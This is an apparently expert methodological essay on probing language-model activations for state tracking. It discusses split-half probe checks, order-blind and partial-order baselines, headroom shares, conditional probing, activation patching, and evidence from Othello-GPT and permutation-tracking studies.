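The probe may also have been applied too early in the text. In the boxes task, Tang and colleagues could read the contents of the queried box at the end of the text, but could not read the contents of the boxes at the operations that changed them. The login sessions contain no question about how many logins have failed. Qwen could wait to compute the count until there is such a question, because each position in a transformer can use the activations at earlier positions.

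#### Does the model store the count?

The author concluded that the count is absent from the activations, not just missed by the probe. This conclusion is too strong, because the author reports only linear probes at the events themselves. The results show only that these probes did not detect the difference between the states there.

Evidence from other counting tasks makes the broader claim doubtful but does not refute it. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) tested an instruction-tuned version of the same model. When asked how often a word appeared in a list of ten copies, the model answered "8". A linear probe nevertheless predicted the true number with an *R*² between 0.964 and 0.990 in layers 22 to 26. But there were only 13 prompts, one for each count from 3 to 15, and every extra word made the prompt longer, so the probe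 could have got the same result from prompt length.

Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, tested seven models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on 40 lists of each length. When a model gave the wrong number of items, a linear probe still recovered the right number in 85–96% of cases. Always guessing the most common number would have been right in 11–26% of cases. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) similarly reports that linear probes could read a running count at every depth tested in six models with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

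These experiments show that models can hold readable counts, at least when the task is to count. The login sessions are harder because nothing indicates that a question about the count will follow, and because the count restarts after each logout. The session's length does not reveal the number of failures since the last logout.

One useful follow-up would be to ask Qwen, at the end of each session, how many logins have failed since the last logout, and to probe the activations after the question. Another would be to probe the original positions for the total number of failures. If the probe could read the total but not the number since the last logout, the difficulty would be the reset. If it could read neither, the model might not be counting, or the probe might be too weak.

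To find the weakest signal the probe can detect, a researcher can add to the activations an artificial signal that separates the two states, then reduce its strength until the probe misses it. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* includes a simpler check of this kind, testing the probing procedure on a feature that gives away the outcome, where it should succeed, and on random noise and shuffled labels, where it should fail.

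### The split-half check

When the probe labels "two failures" as "locked", the model may have miscounted and encoded the wrong state, which the probe then read correctly. Or the activations may not distinguish the states, so the probe's answer was a guess. The probe's confidence doesn't show which happened, because it was 79–93% when the probe was wrong.

The author tried to separate the explanations by training two new probes, each on one half of the original training data. If the activations encode a definite but wrong state, both probes should give the same answer. If they encode no definite state, the probes' answers should depend on chance differences between the two halves and often differ. The two probes agreed on 33.8% of the original probe's errors. When the errors were grouped by true and predicted state, the highest agreement in any group was 62.3%. The author concluded that the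 original probe had been guessing.

The check is quick and worth running, but 34% agreement means little without knowing how often guesses would agree. Two probes that guess evenly and independently between two states agree half the time, so 34% is too low for coin flips. If they guess the same way among all six states, they agree about 17% of the time.

Looking only at errors complicates this further. Suppose that there are two possible answers, and that each half-probe is right with probability *p*, independently of the other. The original probe learned from both halves, so suppose that it follows them when they agree and sides with either one equally often when they disagree. It is then wrong with probability

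(1 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*) = 1 − *p*.

The first term is the probability that both half-probes are wrong, which is the only way they can agree on one of the original probe's errors. Their agreement on the errors is therefore (1 − *p*)² / (1 − *p*) = 1 − *p*. Half-probes at chance accuracy would agree on 50% of the errors, while half-probes that are right 66% of the time would agree on only 34%. In this simple model, low agreement suggests that the half-probes have some information about the state and make different mistakes.

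Guessing also can't easily explain the effect of uneventful turns. After five to eight such turns, the original probe got "two failures" right only 10% of the time, whereas a coin flip between two states would be right 50% of the time. If the half-probes had each independently answered "locked" in 90% of these cases, they would have agreed at least 81% of the time. These positions may be too few to affect the overall agreement much. The author could find out by calculating agreement separately for each number of uneventful turns.

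#### What agreement and disagreement can show

High agreement means that the two probes learned the same rule, but the rule may have nothing to do with the state. If both learned to predict "locked" after a long delay, they would agree on many errors even if the model did not track the account's state. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*. They looked for a direction in a model's activations that separated pleased messages from annoyed ones, and compared the directions from two halves of the data. For Yoruba text in one model, the similarity was 0.943, where 1 means identical, but the direction overlapped almost completely with one that separated long messages from short ones.

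Activations can contain the information even when agreement is low. In another model, the sentiment directions for Yoruba had a similarity of only 0.101, yet a probe at the same layer classified 62.5% of new messages correctly, against 50% for guessing. Each half contained only 28 or 32 pairs of messages. Said and colleagues suggest that different samples may contain different features useful for prediction. The login half-probes also had only half the original data, so the author could check whether their agreement rises with more sessions.

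Agreement over all positions would provide some context. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) proposes that, for certain kinds of classifier, two copies trained on separate data agree about as often as each is correct. If that holds here, a probe that is right on 70% of "two failures" positions would agree with its copy on about 70% of them. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) explains that this equality follows if the classifiers are well calibrated. The login probe may not be well calibrated, at least after long delays, when it misread most cases of "two failures".

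Running the same check on something the probe reads well, such as "logged in", would also help. For comparison, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) trains part-of-speech probes on two halves of a dataset, each with about 88,000 words, and derives a curve from each set of probes. The two sets' curves had a median correlation of 0.93.

Asking the model for its own answer is a more direct way to tell its errors from a probe's. Ait Hou and colleagues trained one set of probes to predict the true number of items and another to predict the model's answer. On lists the models miscounted, the probes for the model's answer were right in only 40–76% of cases, less often than the probes for the true number. Qwen read the login sessions but answered no questions about them, so the experiment cannot show whether the model itself took the account to be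 locked.

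## Adding baselines that know part of the order

A probe can beat the order-blind ceiling even if the activations hold only the counts and the last event. This could realistically happen, because the activations just after an event normally reflect that event. Researchers can test for it by adding baselines that each use part of the order.

### Partial knowledge of the order on the lock

Six of the eight three-event sequences on the two-failure lock have ambiguous bags.

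| Sequence | Bag | Last event | Last two events | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFR | two F, one R | R | FR | locked |
| RFF | two F, one R | F | FF | locked |
| FRF | two F, one R | F | RF | one failure |
| RRF | one F, two R | F | RF | one failure |
| FRR | one F, two R | R | RR | no failures |
| RFR | one F, two R | R | FR | no failures |

A predictor given only the bag gets at most 4 of the 6 sequences right. Given only the last event, it also gets 4, by answering "one failure" after F and "no failures" after R, which is wrong only for RFF and FFR. Given both the bag and the last event, it gets 5, because RFF and FRF are the only sequences with different answers that it cannot tell apart. The last two events without the bag also give 5, and the full order gives all 6.

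A probe that scored 83% on these sequences would therefore exceed the order-blind ceiling of 67% by 16 points, even if the activations held only the counts and the last event. A larger test set would make the gap more statistically significant, but it would not show that the activations held anything more.

### A ladder of baselines

The formula for the order-blind ceiling works for any summary of a sequence. Let *g* be the summary, such as the bag together with the last event. The highest accuracy of any method that depends only on *g* is

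*C*_g = Σᵥ *P*(*g* = *v*) · maxₛ *P*(*s* | *g* = *v*).

The proof is the same as for the bag. If a probe beats *C*_g by more than sampling error, the activations must contain information beyond *g*. Adding detail to the summary *g* can raise *C*_g but never lower it.

The table gives the limits for the lock's ambiguous bags when all orderings are equally likely. "Time since the last reset" is the number of events after the last R.

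| The baseline knows | Three events | Four events | Explanation that a higher probe score excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common each state is | 2/6 (33%) | 4/10 (40%) | The probe gives one answer every time |
| The bag | 4/6 (67%) | 6/10 (60%) | The activations hold only the counts |
| The last event | 4/6 (67%) | 7/10 (70%) | They hold only the latest event |
| The bag and the last event | 5/6 (83%) | 8/10 (80%) | They hold the counts and the latest event |
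| The last two events | 5/6 (83%) | 8/10 (80%) | They hold a short list of recent events |
| Time since the last reset | 5/6 (83%) | 8/10 (80%) | They hold a clock that restarts at each reset |
| The bag and the last two events | 6/6 (100%) | 9/10 (90%) | They hold the counts and a short list |
| The bag and time since the last reset | 6/6 (100%) | 9/10 (90%) | They hold the counts and the clock |

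A probe that beats two baselines separately may still not beat a baseline that combines them, so it is important to include the combined baselines. For example, a probe that scores 75% on the three-event sequences beats both the bag and the last event, but not a baseline that uses both.

The last two baselines in the table leave no headroom on the three-event test because it is too short. With four events, both fail on the same pair of sequences, RFFR and FRFR. RFFR locks the account and FRFR leaves it with no failures, but they have the same bag, the same last two events, and the same times since the last reset and the last failure. All of these baselines score 50% on a test made of such pairs, in which only the early events change places. A latch has no such pairs, because its last event always determines the state.

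Most of the limits take little computation with the counting table described earlier, if it also records the last one or two events of each ordering. The program then picks the most likely state for each combination of bag and recent events. When researchers have to estimate the limits from a log, more detailed summaries split the data into smaller groups, which makes the plug-in estimate more biased.

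#### Events that can be undone

Knowing the last few events helps much less if every event can be undone. In the earlier task with three objects in a row, each event swaps either the first two or the last two. A predictor that knows the last *k* of *n* events can undo them, so it only has to guess the arrangement after the first *n* − *k*. If it also knows the bag, it knows the counts for those earlier events, so its limit is the order-blind ceiling for *n* − *k* events.

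Adding the last two events to the bag raises the limit from 45.2% to 49.2% for ten events and from 36.1% to 37.1% for 20. If a probe clearly beats the order-blind limit on such a task, its result is much harder to explain by recent events than the same result on the lock would be.

### How many recent events the activations hold

The right number of recent events to include depends on what a probe can read from the activations. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) trained linear probes on the activations at a single position to identify the current token and each of the three tokens before it. In Llama-2-7B, these probes did consistently worse at the last token of a subject's name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", than at other kinds of token. The activations there seemed to lose information about both that token and the ones before it.

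Researchers should therefore check that the last event is readable, especially if its name takes several tokens. They can train a probe to predict the last event from the same activations, then the event before it, and so on until the probe does no better than a predictor without the activations. Tang and colleagues ran a similar check in the boxes task. They used probes to predict which objects the text had mentioned, to confirm that the activations held such basic information.

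*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that transformer language models turn different inputs into different activations. It reports no exceptions in billions of tests on six models and gives an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input text from the activations. In principle, a probe with no limits on its complexity could therefore recover the whole sequence and work out the state itself, even if the model had not, so a high score is informative only because real probes are limited.

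A linear probe can still do some of the work. Suppose the activations held a plain list of three lock events, with *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ equal to 1 for F and 0 for R. A linear probe could use these scores:

- locked: 2*a*₁ + 2*a*₂ + 4*a*₃ − 3
- one failure: 2*a*₁ + *a*₂ + 4*a*₃ − 2.5
- no failures: 0

The highest score gives the right state for all eight sequences. For example, the scores for RFF are 3, 2.5 and 0, so the probe predicts "locked". A probe can therefore get a perfect result on three events even if the model only stores the events and never combines them.

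No linear probe can get every five-event sequence right. FFRRR and RRFFR lock the account, while FRFRR and RFRFR leave it with no failures. The probe's score for "locked" minus its score for "no failures" is a constant plus a weight for each position that has an F. Each pair of sequences has exactly one F at each of positions 1 to 4, so the two differences add up to the same total for both pairs. If the probe gets both locked sequences right, that total is positive, so the probe must score "locked" higher than "no failures" for at least one of the other two sequences, which is wrong.

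The probe could still get most five-event sequences right from a plain list of events, so a score below 100% does not rule out that the model stores only such a list. A direct check is to train the same kind of probe on the list itself, without the model, and use its score as another baseline.

### What the login result leaves open

The probe on login sessions scored 80.8% at ambiguous positions, where the order-blind ceiling was 60.4%. But *whack a mole with a broken hammer* reports no baseline that is given the last event. Such a baseline could do well on some states because, unless the agent has already broken a rule, a successful login always leads to "logged in" and a logout to "zero failures". The probe read both of these states well and did worst on states that depend on a count of failures, so the 20-point gap seems to come mostly from distinctions that may need less tracking.

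How much the last event helps depends on the bag. If a session consists of one login and one logout, the last event shows their order. In the three reordered sessions shown earlier, the last event is always a failed login but the final states differ, so knowing the last event adds nothing. The number of events since the logout does give the state in those sessions.

The last event may be a read or another turn that cannot change the state, so the baselines should also include the last event that could have changed it. They should also include the time since the last failed login, because the probe's answers changed so much as uneventful turns passed. The published scores do not show whether a predictor with the bag and the last event would score below or above 80.8%, but the author generated the sessions and could easily check.

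### Headroom and the share recovered

Garg proposes a general way to report such comparisons. Before looking at any probe scores, the researcher declares a set of simple inputs, such as the bag or the bag with the last event. The best score from those inputs is what Garg calls the floor, which is the same thing as a baseline on the ladder. Garg's "ceiling" is the full-input limit, not the order-blind ceiling. The headroom is the difference between them, and the probe's result becomes

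share recovered = (probe − baseline) / (full-input limit − baseline).

A probe can score below the "floor", in which case the share is negative.

For the login study, the events determine the state, so the full-input limit is 100%. The share is

(80.8 − 60.4) / (100 − 60.4) = 20.4 / 39.6,

or about 52%. This sounds like substantial tracking, but on the three-event lock, activations that held only the bag and the last event would recover half of the headroom above the bag. The share would also shrink with a stronger baseline. If the bag and the last event together reached 70% on the login sessions, the probe would recover 36% of what remained. If they reached 75%, it would recover 23%.

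Garg recommends a nested series of baselines, each including the inputs of the one before, so that readers can see how much the choice of baseline matters. It mattered little for a chemistry model fine-tuned to predict the gap between two energy levels in a molecule. A probe for one of the two levels recovered 71% of the headroom above the simplest of four baselines and 69% of the headroom above the richest. The choice matters much more in Othello, as shown below.

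#### Two ways to lose the headroom

Garg proves that headroom can vanish for two reasons. Let *T* be a numerical target that depends on the simple inputs *O* and a hidden quantity *Z*, and let *X* be the rest of the input, which may reveal *Z*. Then the headroom, measured in *R*², is at most the smaller of

E[*L*(*O*)² · Var(*Z* | *O*)] / Var(*T*) and *M*² · *I*(*X*; *Z* | *O*) / (2 · Var(*T*)).

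Here *L*(*O*) is an upper limit on how fast the target changes with *Z*, *M* is the most the target can change, and *I*(*X*; *Z* | *O*) is the information *X* gives about *Z* beyond what *O* gives.

The left-hand bound is small, and the baseline rises towards the full-input limit, when the target barely depends on the hidden quantity. In state tracking, the hidden quantity corresponds to the order of events. Order doesn't matter on a toggle, so the headroom is zero. Order rarely matters on the 20-event lock, because almost every sequence ends in "locked".

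When the input contains little information about the hidden quantity, the right-hand bound is small and the full-input limit falls towards the baseline. This cannot happen if the model receives every event in order, but it can with real logs. Suppose a log records times only to the minute and lists events within a minute in arbitrary order. If all three lock events fall within one minute, even a perfect reader of the log can recover only the bag of events, not their order. The full-input limit on ambiguous bags then drops from 100% to 67%, and no probe could show tracking.

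Garg's simulated scientific studies are mostly an example of the second case. When the studies became noisier, the baseline for one quantity rose only from 0.01 to 0.09, so the headroom shrank mainly because the full-input limit fell.

When the headroom is small but not zero, the share recovered becomes unstable. Other researchers had trained probes to read a user's level of education from a chatbot's activations, and the probes were right for 96% of conversations. Garg found that a classifier using only short strings of words and letters from the text reached 97%, so the probes' share was −24%. A second set of probes, at 93%, had a share of −117%. On the 20-event lock, where the headroom is 1.6 points, a change of half a point in the probe's score would move the share by about 31 points. Comparing the raw scores is better in such cases.

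### Adding the activations to a baseline

Comparing a probe's score with a baseline's can miss information that the activations add. If the activations on the three-event lock held only the last event, a probe would get 4 of the 6 ambiguous sequences right, the same as the bag. Combining the activations with the bag would give 5 of 6, because the bag doesn't record which event came last.

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) developed a method that trains one probe on the baseline inputs alone and another on the baseline inputs and the activations together, then subtracts the first score from the second. The difference measures what the activations add to the baseline, and it isn't reduced when they lack information the baseline already has. In the lock example, the difference is 1/6, or about 17 percentage points.

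"Conditional probing: measuring usable information beyond a baseline" examines where language models hold information about parts of speech. The baseline is the vector for each word before the model takes its context into account, and the gain over it is the reduction in the probe's average log loss, in bits. With simple subtraction, ELMo's first layer added 0.20 bits and its second 0.16. With conditional probing, they added 0.22 and 0.20, so the second layer had lost less information about context than subtraction suggested. In RoBERTa, a larger model, simple subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech faded in the later layers, but conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word itself did.

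The login probe may have a similar problem. Its overall error was 11.4%. It was wrong at 19.2% of ambiguous positions, which made up at most 49% of the total, so these mistakes account for at most 9.4 points of that error. If both scores come from the same probe, at least 2 points came from positions where the bag determines the state, and an order-blind method would have made no mistakes there. The probe's share of the headroom is therefore at most 41% over all positions, compared with 52% at ambiguous positions. Giving the probe the bag as an extra input would show how much the activations add.

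A linear probe may make poor use of raw counts, as the toggle example showed. If the researcher knows the probability of each state given the bag, it is better to supply the logarithms of those probabilities, after replacing any zero probability with a very small number. A standard linear classifier can then reproduce the best order-blind answer by giving each logarithm a weight of 1, so any reliable improvement over that answer must come from the activations.

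The gain still has to be compared with the headroom. In Garg's simulated studies, the conditional gain for one quantity fell from 0.58 to 0.31 when the data became noisier. But the headroom, estimated with the same kind of probe, also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The share of the headroom recovered was therefore about 95% both times.

### The Othello baselines

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of legal Othello moves, then probed it for whether each square was black, white or empty. The main baseline was an untrained copy of the model. The best linear probe was wrong for 20.4% of squares on the trained model and 26.7% on the untrained one, so training seemed to add little. But when the probes were small neural networks, the error rate was 1.7% on the trained model and 25.4% on the untrained one.

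*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) changed the labels from black, white and empty to "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player to move. A linear probe's accuracy was 99.6% with the new labels and 75.0% with the old ones. The two sets of labels contain the same information if the probe knows whose turn it is, but "mine" switches between black and white every turn. A linear probe cannot make that switch because it only adds up its inputs, so one input cannot reverse the effect of another.

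Neither comparison shows how much of the board a method could get right without working out which discs flip. Garg built three nested baselines to measure this. He tested them and new probes at eight positions in each of 1,000 random games. The last three columns give the share of the headroom that each probe recovered.

| The baseline knows | Accuracy | Linear probe, black/white (74%) | Nonlinear probe, black/white (89%) | Linear probe, mine/theirs (99%) |
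|---|---|---|---|---|
| The square and the move number | 62% | 33% | 72% | 96% |
| Also whether one of the last four moves was on the square, who made it, and how far away the last move was | 66% | 24% | 68% | 96% |
| Also whether anyone has played on the square, who, and how long ago | 80% | −30% | 45% | 92% |

These accuracies use the labels black, white and empty. With "mine" and "theirs" as labels, the third baseline scores 81% and the others are unchanged. The third baseline predicts the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped, so the gap between its accuracy and 100% is due entirely to flips. The linear black/white probe closes none of this gap, while the linear mine/theirs probe closes nearly all of it, which is strong evidence that the activations reflect the flips.

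The lowest baseline agrees with an earlier result. Nanda and colleagues scored 61.8% by always choosing the most likely colour for each square at each move number, which uses the same information as this baseline.

The nonlinear probe's 45% probably understates how much information the activations contain. Garg trained the probes on only about 4,700 positions per square and describes their scores as lower bounds. Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probe classified 98.3% of squares correctly, which would recover more than 90% of the headroom if the baseline scored the same on their games.

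Conditional probing leads to the same conclusions. When Garg added the activations to a linear probe that already had the third baseline's inputs, its accuracy on black, white and empty went from 76.8% to 76.7%. On mine, theirs and empty, it rose from 80.8% to 98.9%.

#### What a bag of moves could achieve

Garg's strongest baseline uses some information about move order. It includes who placed each disc, which depends on the move number, and how long ago the disc was placed. This makes it a more demanding test in some ways, but it does not give the order-blind ceiling, and Garg reports none for a pure bag of moves.

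The published scores give a lower bound on the order-blind ceiling. No square can be played twice in Othello, so the bag is the set of squares played so far, which is enough to identify every empty square. Empty squares made up about 46% of Garg's test. Guessing the more common colour for the remaining 54% would be right at least half the time, so the ceiling is at least 73%. The linear black/white probe, at 74%, is barely above this lower bound and may well be below the actual ceiling.

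The ceiling could be above 80%. Garg's baselines describe one square at a time and leave out which neighbouring squares have discs, even though this affects the chance of a flip. A classifier trained on the full set of played squares would give a useful estimate of the ceiling. The classifier is very unlikely to come close to 99%, because the same squares played in a different order often produce different colours.

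Garg also notes that a baseline with approximate rules for flips would score higher. The model itself may use such rules. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, found evidence that Othello-GPT computes the board with many independent rules, each covering a small part of it, although the researchers could not rule out that it also learned a single compact algorithm. A baseline with enough of these rules might leave almost no headroom. But that baseline would also be computing the board from the moves, so if the model only matched its score, that would not count against the claim that the model does the same.

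## Testing whether the model updates and uses the state

If a probe beats every baseline, the activations contain more information about the state than the counts and the recent events do. This doesn't show how the model gets that information. It might update the state after each event, combine the events in some other way, or compute the state only when a question comes. The model's output also might not depend on the information. To find out, researchers have to compare layers and positions, and change the activations as well as read them.

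### Two ways to combine 100 rearrangements

The most detailed evidence about updating comes from the permutation experiments of Li, Guo and Andreas. They generated one million sequences of 100 rearrangements for each of two tasks, one with three objects and one with five. They trained Pythia and GPT-2 models to give the arrangement after every rearrangement in the sequence.

A transformer that worked step by step would use its first layer to compute the state after the first event, its second layer to compute the state after the second, and so on. With 12 layers, it could follow only about 12 events. The researchers found no evidence that their models worked this way. Each model instead learned one of two other methods.

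The associative method merges neighbouring stretches of events. In the two-failure lock, for example, the model would need to store which state each stretch leads to from every possible starting state.

| Stretch | From no failures | From one failure | From locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| RF | one failure | one failure | locked |
| FR | no failures | locked | locked |

RFFR is RF followed by FR. Starting from no failures, RF leads to one failure, and FR then leads to locked. FRFR is FR twice, and each FR leads from no failures back to no failures. The order of the stretches matters, but the model can work out the effect of each stretch without knowing what came before it. After layer *l*, a position can hold the combined effect of the last 2^*l* events, so seven layers are enough for 100 events.

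In the parity-associative method, a few early layers first take a shortcut by counting the odd events, which is enough to give the parity of the final arrangement (whether it is odd or even). The model then works out the rest of the arrangement by merging stretches of events.

Results from linear probes at different depths fit these descriptions. In both kinds of model, the length of the sequences whose final state the probes could read grew roughly exponentially with depth, whereas a step-by-step method would add one event per layer. The parity-associative models with three objects also had an earlier stage, at around the second layer, where the probe gave the right arrangement a probability of 1/3 on average. A probe that can read only the parity should give this probability, which is also the accuracy that the best order-blind method approaches on long sequences.

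Deeper layers exceeded 1/3 in both kinds of model. A researcher who probed only the second layer would have found no evidence of order in a model that computed the exact arrangement in later layers.

A linear probe could not recover parity from the middle layers of the associative models or, in some of them, even from the last layer. Failing to recover a simple feature therefore does not prove that the model lacks a more detailed one.

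### Tracing the first event through the layers

Li, Guo and Andreas used activation patching to find out which activations the model uses. In this method, researchers run a model on one input, save some of its activations, and copy them into a run on another input. If the second run's output moves towards the first run's output, the copied activations affect the output.

They took pairs of sequences that differed only in the first event and therefore ended in different arrangements. While the model processed one sequence, they replaced the activations at the first *t* positions of a single layer with those from the other. In early layers, replacing a short prefix was enough to make the model give the other sequence's final arrangement. The required prefix grew exponentially with depth, because in deeper layers the model had already combined the first event with later ones and stored the results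 at later positions. If the model tracked the state one event at a time, the required prefix would grow by only one position per layer.

The parity-associative models showed the same pattern as the associative models when both sequences had the same parity. When the parities differed, copying a prefix after the early layers transferred everything except the parity. The model had already computed the parity of the sequence it was processing, so it gave an arrangement with that parity.

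These models also had attention heads (the components that move information between positions) that read almost only from odd events. In one three-object model, the strongest such head favoured odd events at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3% for the strongest head in an associative model.

The researchers point out that a model that uses one of the methods must show these patterns, but that other methods could also produce them. I think the evidence against step-by-step updating is stronger than the evidence for either exact method.

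### What happens on longer sequences

Models using either method were almost perfectly accurate up to about the length of their training sequences, but their accuracy fell steeply beyond it. The associative models usually stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity-associative models did, and they started getting both the parity and the arrangement wrong at the same length. The parity-associative models still gave the right parity at lengths where they no longer gave the right arrangement. A model can therefore score above the order-blind ceiling on short sequences and fall back towards it on longer ones.

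In one experiment, five GPT-2 models trained on sequences of gradually increasing length all handled 25 events perfectly. The two that learned the associative method could also handle 50 events without further training, but the three that learned the parity-associative method could not.

Zhang and Li found a more extreme version in small transformers trained from scratch. After five million training updates, a model trained to track the arrangement of four objects was reliable for only the first nine events. From the 17th event onwards, it gave the right parity 99.7% of the time, but only 8.3% of those answers were the right arrangement. That is about 1 in 12, and there are 12 arrangements of each parity, so the model was guessing among them. In 28 training runs on similar tasks, when sequences were longer than the models could track exactly, shuffling the earlier events hardly changed their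 predictions.

Reporting probe results separately by sequence length is important because an average over all lengths could hide that a model tracks the first few events exactly and only counts the events after that.

### Models that wait for the question

Li, Guo and Andreas trained their models to give the state after every event. A language model reading ordinary text has not been trained to do this, and may not update the state when an event occurs. In the boxes task, Tang and colleagues found no complete record of the boxes at the end of the text. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) uses patching to study a similar task in four Gemma and Llama models.

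In a typical text, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The next sentence swaps the contents of R and S, and the model must then say what R contains. Information about the sock went directly from the word "sock" in the original description to the answer position. If the model had updated its record at the swap, that information should have reached the answer through the updated record for Box R. Information about the boxes travelled through the swap sentence, and patching had a stronger effect at the answer position than at the end of that sentence.

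Oh and Demberg conclude that the models keep the original pairs and use the swap to redirect the search when they reach the question. To test this, they copied the attention patterns of a small group of heads in Gemma 2 9B from a text whose answer was in a different place. This raised the score of the object in that place by 6.79. When the other text had different objects but the answer was in the same place, copying raised the score of its answer by only 0.26.

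A text with one swap has no order of events to track, so the experiment does not show how the models would combine several swaps that affect the same box. But it does support probing and patching at the question as well as at the events.

### Exchanging activations between sequences with the same bag

Researchers can combine patching with the order-blind control by swapping activations between two sequences that have the same bag but end in different states, and checking whether the model's later behaviour follows the swapped-in state. On the lock, FRFR, which ends in the "no failures" state, and RFFR, which ends in the "locked" state, are a good pair because they also share their last two events.

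1. Run the model on both sequences and save the activations at the fourth event.
2. Run it on FRFR again, replacing the activations at the fourth event, from a chosen layer onwards, with those from RFFR.
3. Add another F and ask for the state of the account.
4. Repeat the test in the other direction.

Without the exchange, the right answers are "one failure" for FRFRF and "locked" for RFFRF. If the model uses the state it computed at the fourth event, the exchange should reverse these answers. The extra F makes the test more demanding because, when the copied state is "no failures", the model has to update it to "one failure" rather than repeat a stored answer.

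Exchanging activations between FFRR and RFFR, which both lock the account, should not change the model's answers. If it does, the exchange is probably disrupting the model in some other way. Another useful control is to change the activations by the same amount in a random direction.

The result also depends on how much researchers copy. If they copy every position at every layer, the model is in effect processing the other sequence, so the test is bound to succeed. If they copy only one position, the test can fail even if the model uses the state, because later positions can still read the original events. Copying the answer position near the output only transfers the answer. It is best to start by copying a little and report how the result changes as more is copied.

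To test whether the model uses what the probe reads, researchers can exchange only that part of the activations. Let *h*ᵣ be the activations of the sequence being run, *h*_d those of the other sequence, called the donor, and *P* the projection onto the directions that the probe uses. The new activations are

*h*ᵣ + *P*(*h*_d − *h*ᵣ).

If the model's behaviour follows the donor after this change, but not when all the other directions are exchanged instead, the probe has found something the model uses.

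#### A recent test in recurrent networks

Zhang and Li ran a similar experiment on LSTMs and GRUs, which read one event at a time and carry forward a fixed-size memory. The networks learned to track the 60 even permutations of five objects. At one stage of training, they had learned where two of the objects were, which leaves three possible arrangements, so they gave the right one about a third of the time. This is strong evidence that they used the order of the events, because the best order-blind accuracy on long sequences is only about 1/60.

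The researchers took one layer's memory from a donor sequence, copied it into a run on another sequence, and let the network read that sequence's remaining events. They then copied only the directions that best distinguished the two objects' positions. Three directions were enough in four networks, and seven in the other two. Over the next 50 events, 90.0–99.9% of predictions matched the two objects' positions in the donor sequence, updated by the new events. When the researchers copied all the other directions instead, 89.1–99.9% of predictions still matched the original sequence.

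This is strong evidence that the networks update and use a partial state. Exchanging three directions is much more informative than copying the entire memory, which would have shown little because a recurrent network has no other access to past events.

#### Choosing the right behaviour to measure

Exchanging activations can have a large effect on one behaviour and almost none on another. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports an exploratory test on the written reasoning of Qwen3.5-4B. Just before the model mentioned one candidate answer, the researchers replaced its activations at layer 20 with those from just before it mentioned another. The model then mentioned the other candidate with a probability of 70%, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the exchange.

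A researcher who measured only the next mention would have wrongly concluded that these activations controlled the answer. For the lock, measuring only the next word after the exchange would be an equivalent mistake, so it is better to measure answers about the account after further events.

### Editing the Othello board

Researchers can also edit a state directly, without a donor sequence. In 2022, Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed Othello-GPT's activations at the latest move until their nonlinear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. This leaves the set of occupied squares unchanged, so the model's predictions should change only if they depend on more than which squares are occupied.

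The researchers compared the edited board's *N* legal moves with the model's *N* highest-ranked moves, counting each missing legal move and each illegal move as an error. Judged against the edited board, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is particularly convincing because the model could not have memorised the legal moves for those boards.

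The edit had to cover several layers, although a probe can read the board from a single layer. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) explains that the model builds and uses the board over many layers. If researchers edit only one layer, later layers can still use information that the edit did not reach.

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues simplified the method with their "mine" and "yours" labels. Adding the probe's direction for the desired colour at every layer reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting it reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, measured against a board without the flip. Together with the strong Othello baselines, which leave out flips, these edits are good evidence that the model computes the flips and uses them.

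The model may not rely on the board alone to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, and more often towards the end, the right moves could sometimes be read from an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model may also use simpler rules when few squares are empty. Their edits still worked in late positions, so the model still seems to use the board there.

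### Different histories that lead to the same state

A model that tracks the state should also behave the same way after any two sequences that end in the same state. For example, if the same events follow FFRR and RFFR, the model should give the same answers in both cases. Its activations need not match, and Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different inputs produce different activations.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into two tests that need only the model's predictions.

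- The compression test takes two sequences that end in the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both.
- The distinction test takes two sequences that end in different states and checks whether the model finds the continuations that are legal after only one of them.

The compression and distinction tests are both necessary. A model that makes the same predictions after every sequence passes the compression test perfectly but fails the distinction test, while one that treats every history as unique can pass the distinction test but fail the compression test.

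The continuations also have to be long enough. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A model that gives every column the same probability, whatever the board looks like, still makes a legal next move in more than 99% of states. The legal moves on two boards differ only once a column is full on one of them. In the three-failure login protocol, one further login attempt is enough to distinguish "two failures" from "locked", but distinguishing "one failure" from "two failures" takes two.

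The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, then probed them for the current intersection. A score of 1 is perfect on each of the last three measures in the table. Precision is the share of the model's distinguishing continuations that are correct, and recall is the share of the true distinguishing continuations that the model finds.

| Training routes | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
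|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with varied street lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
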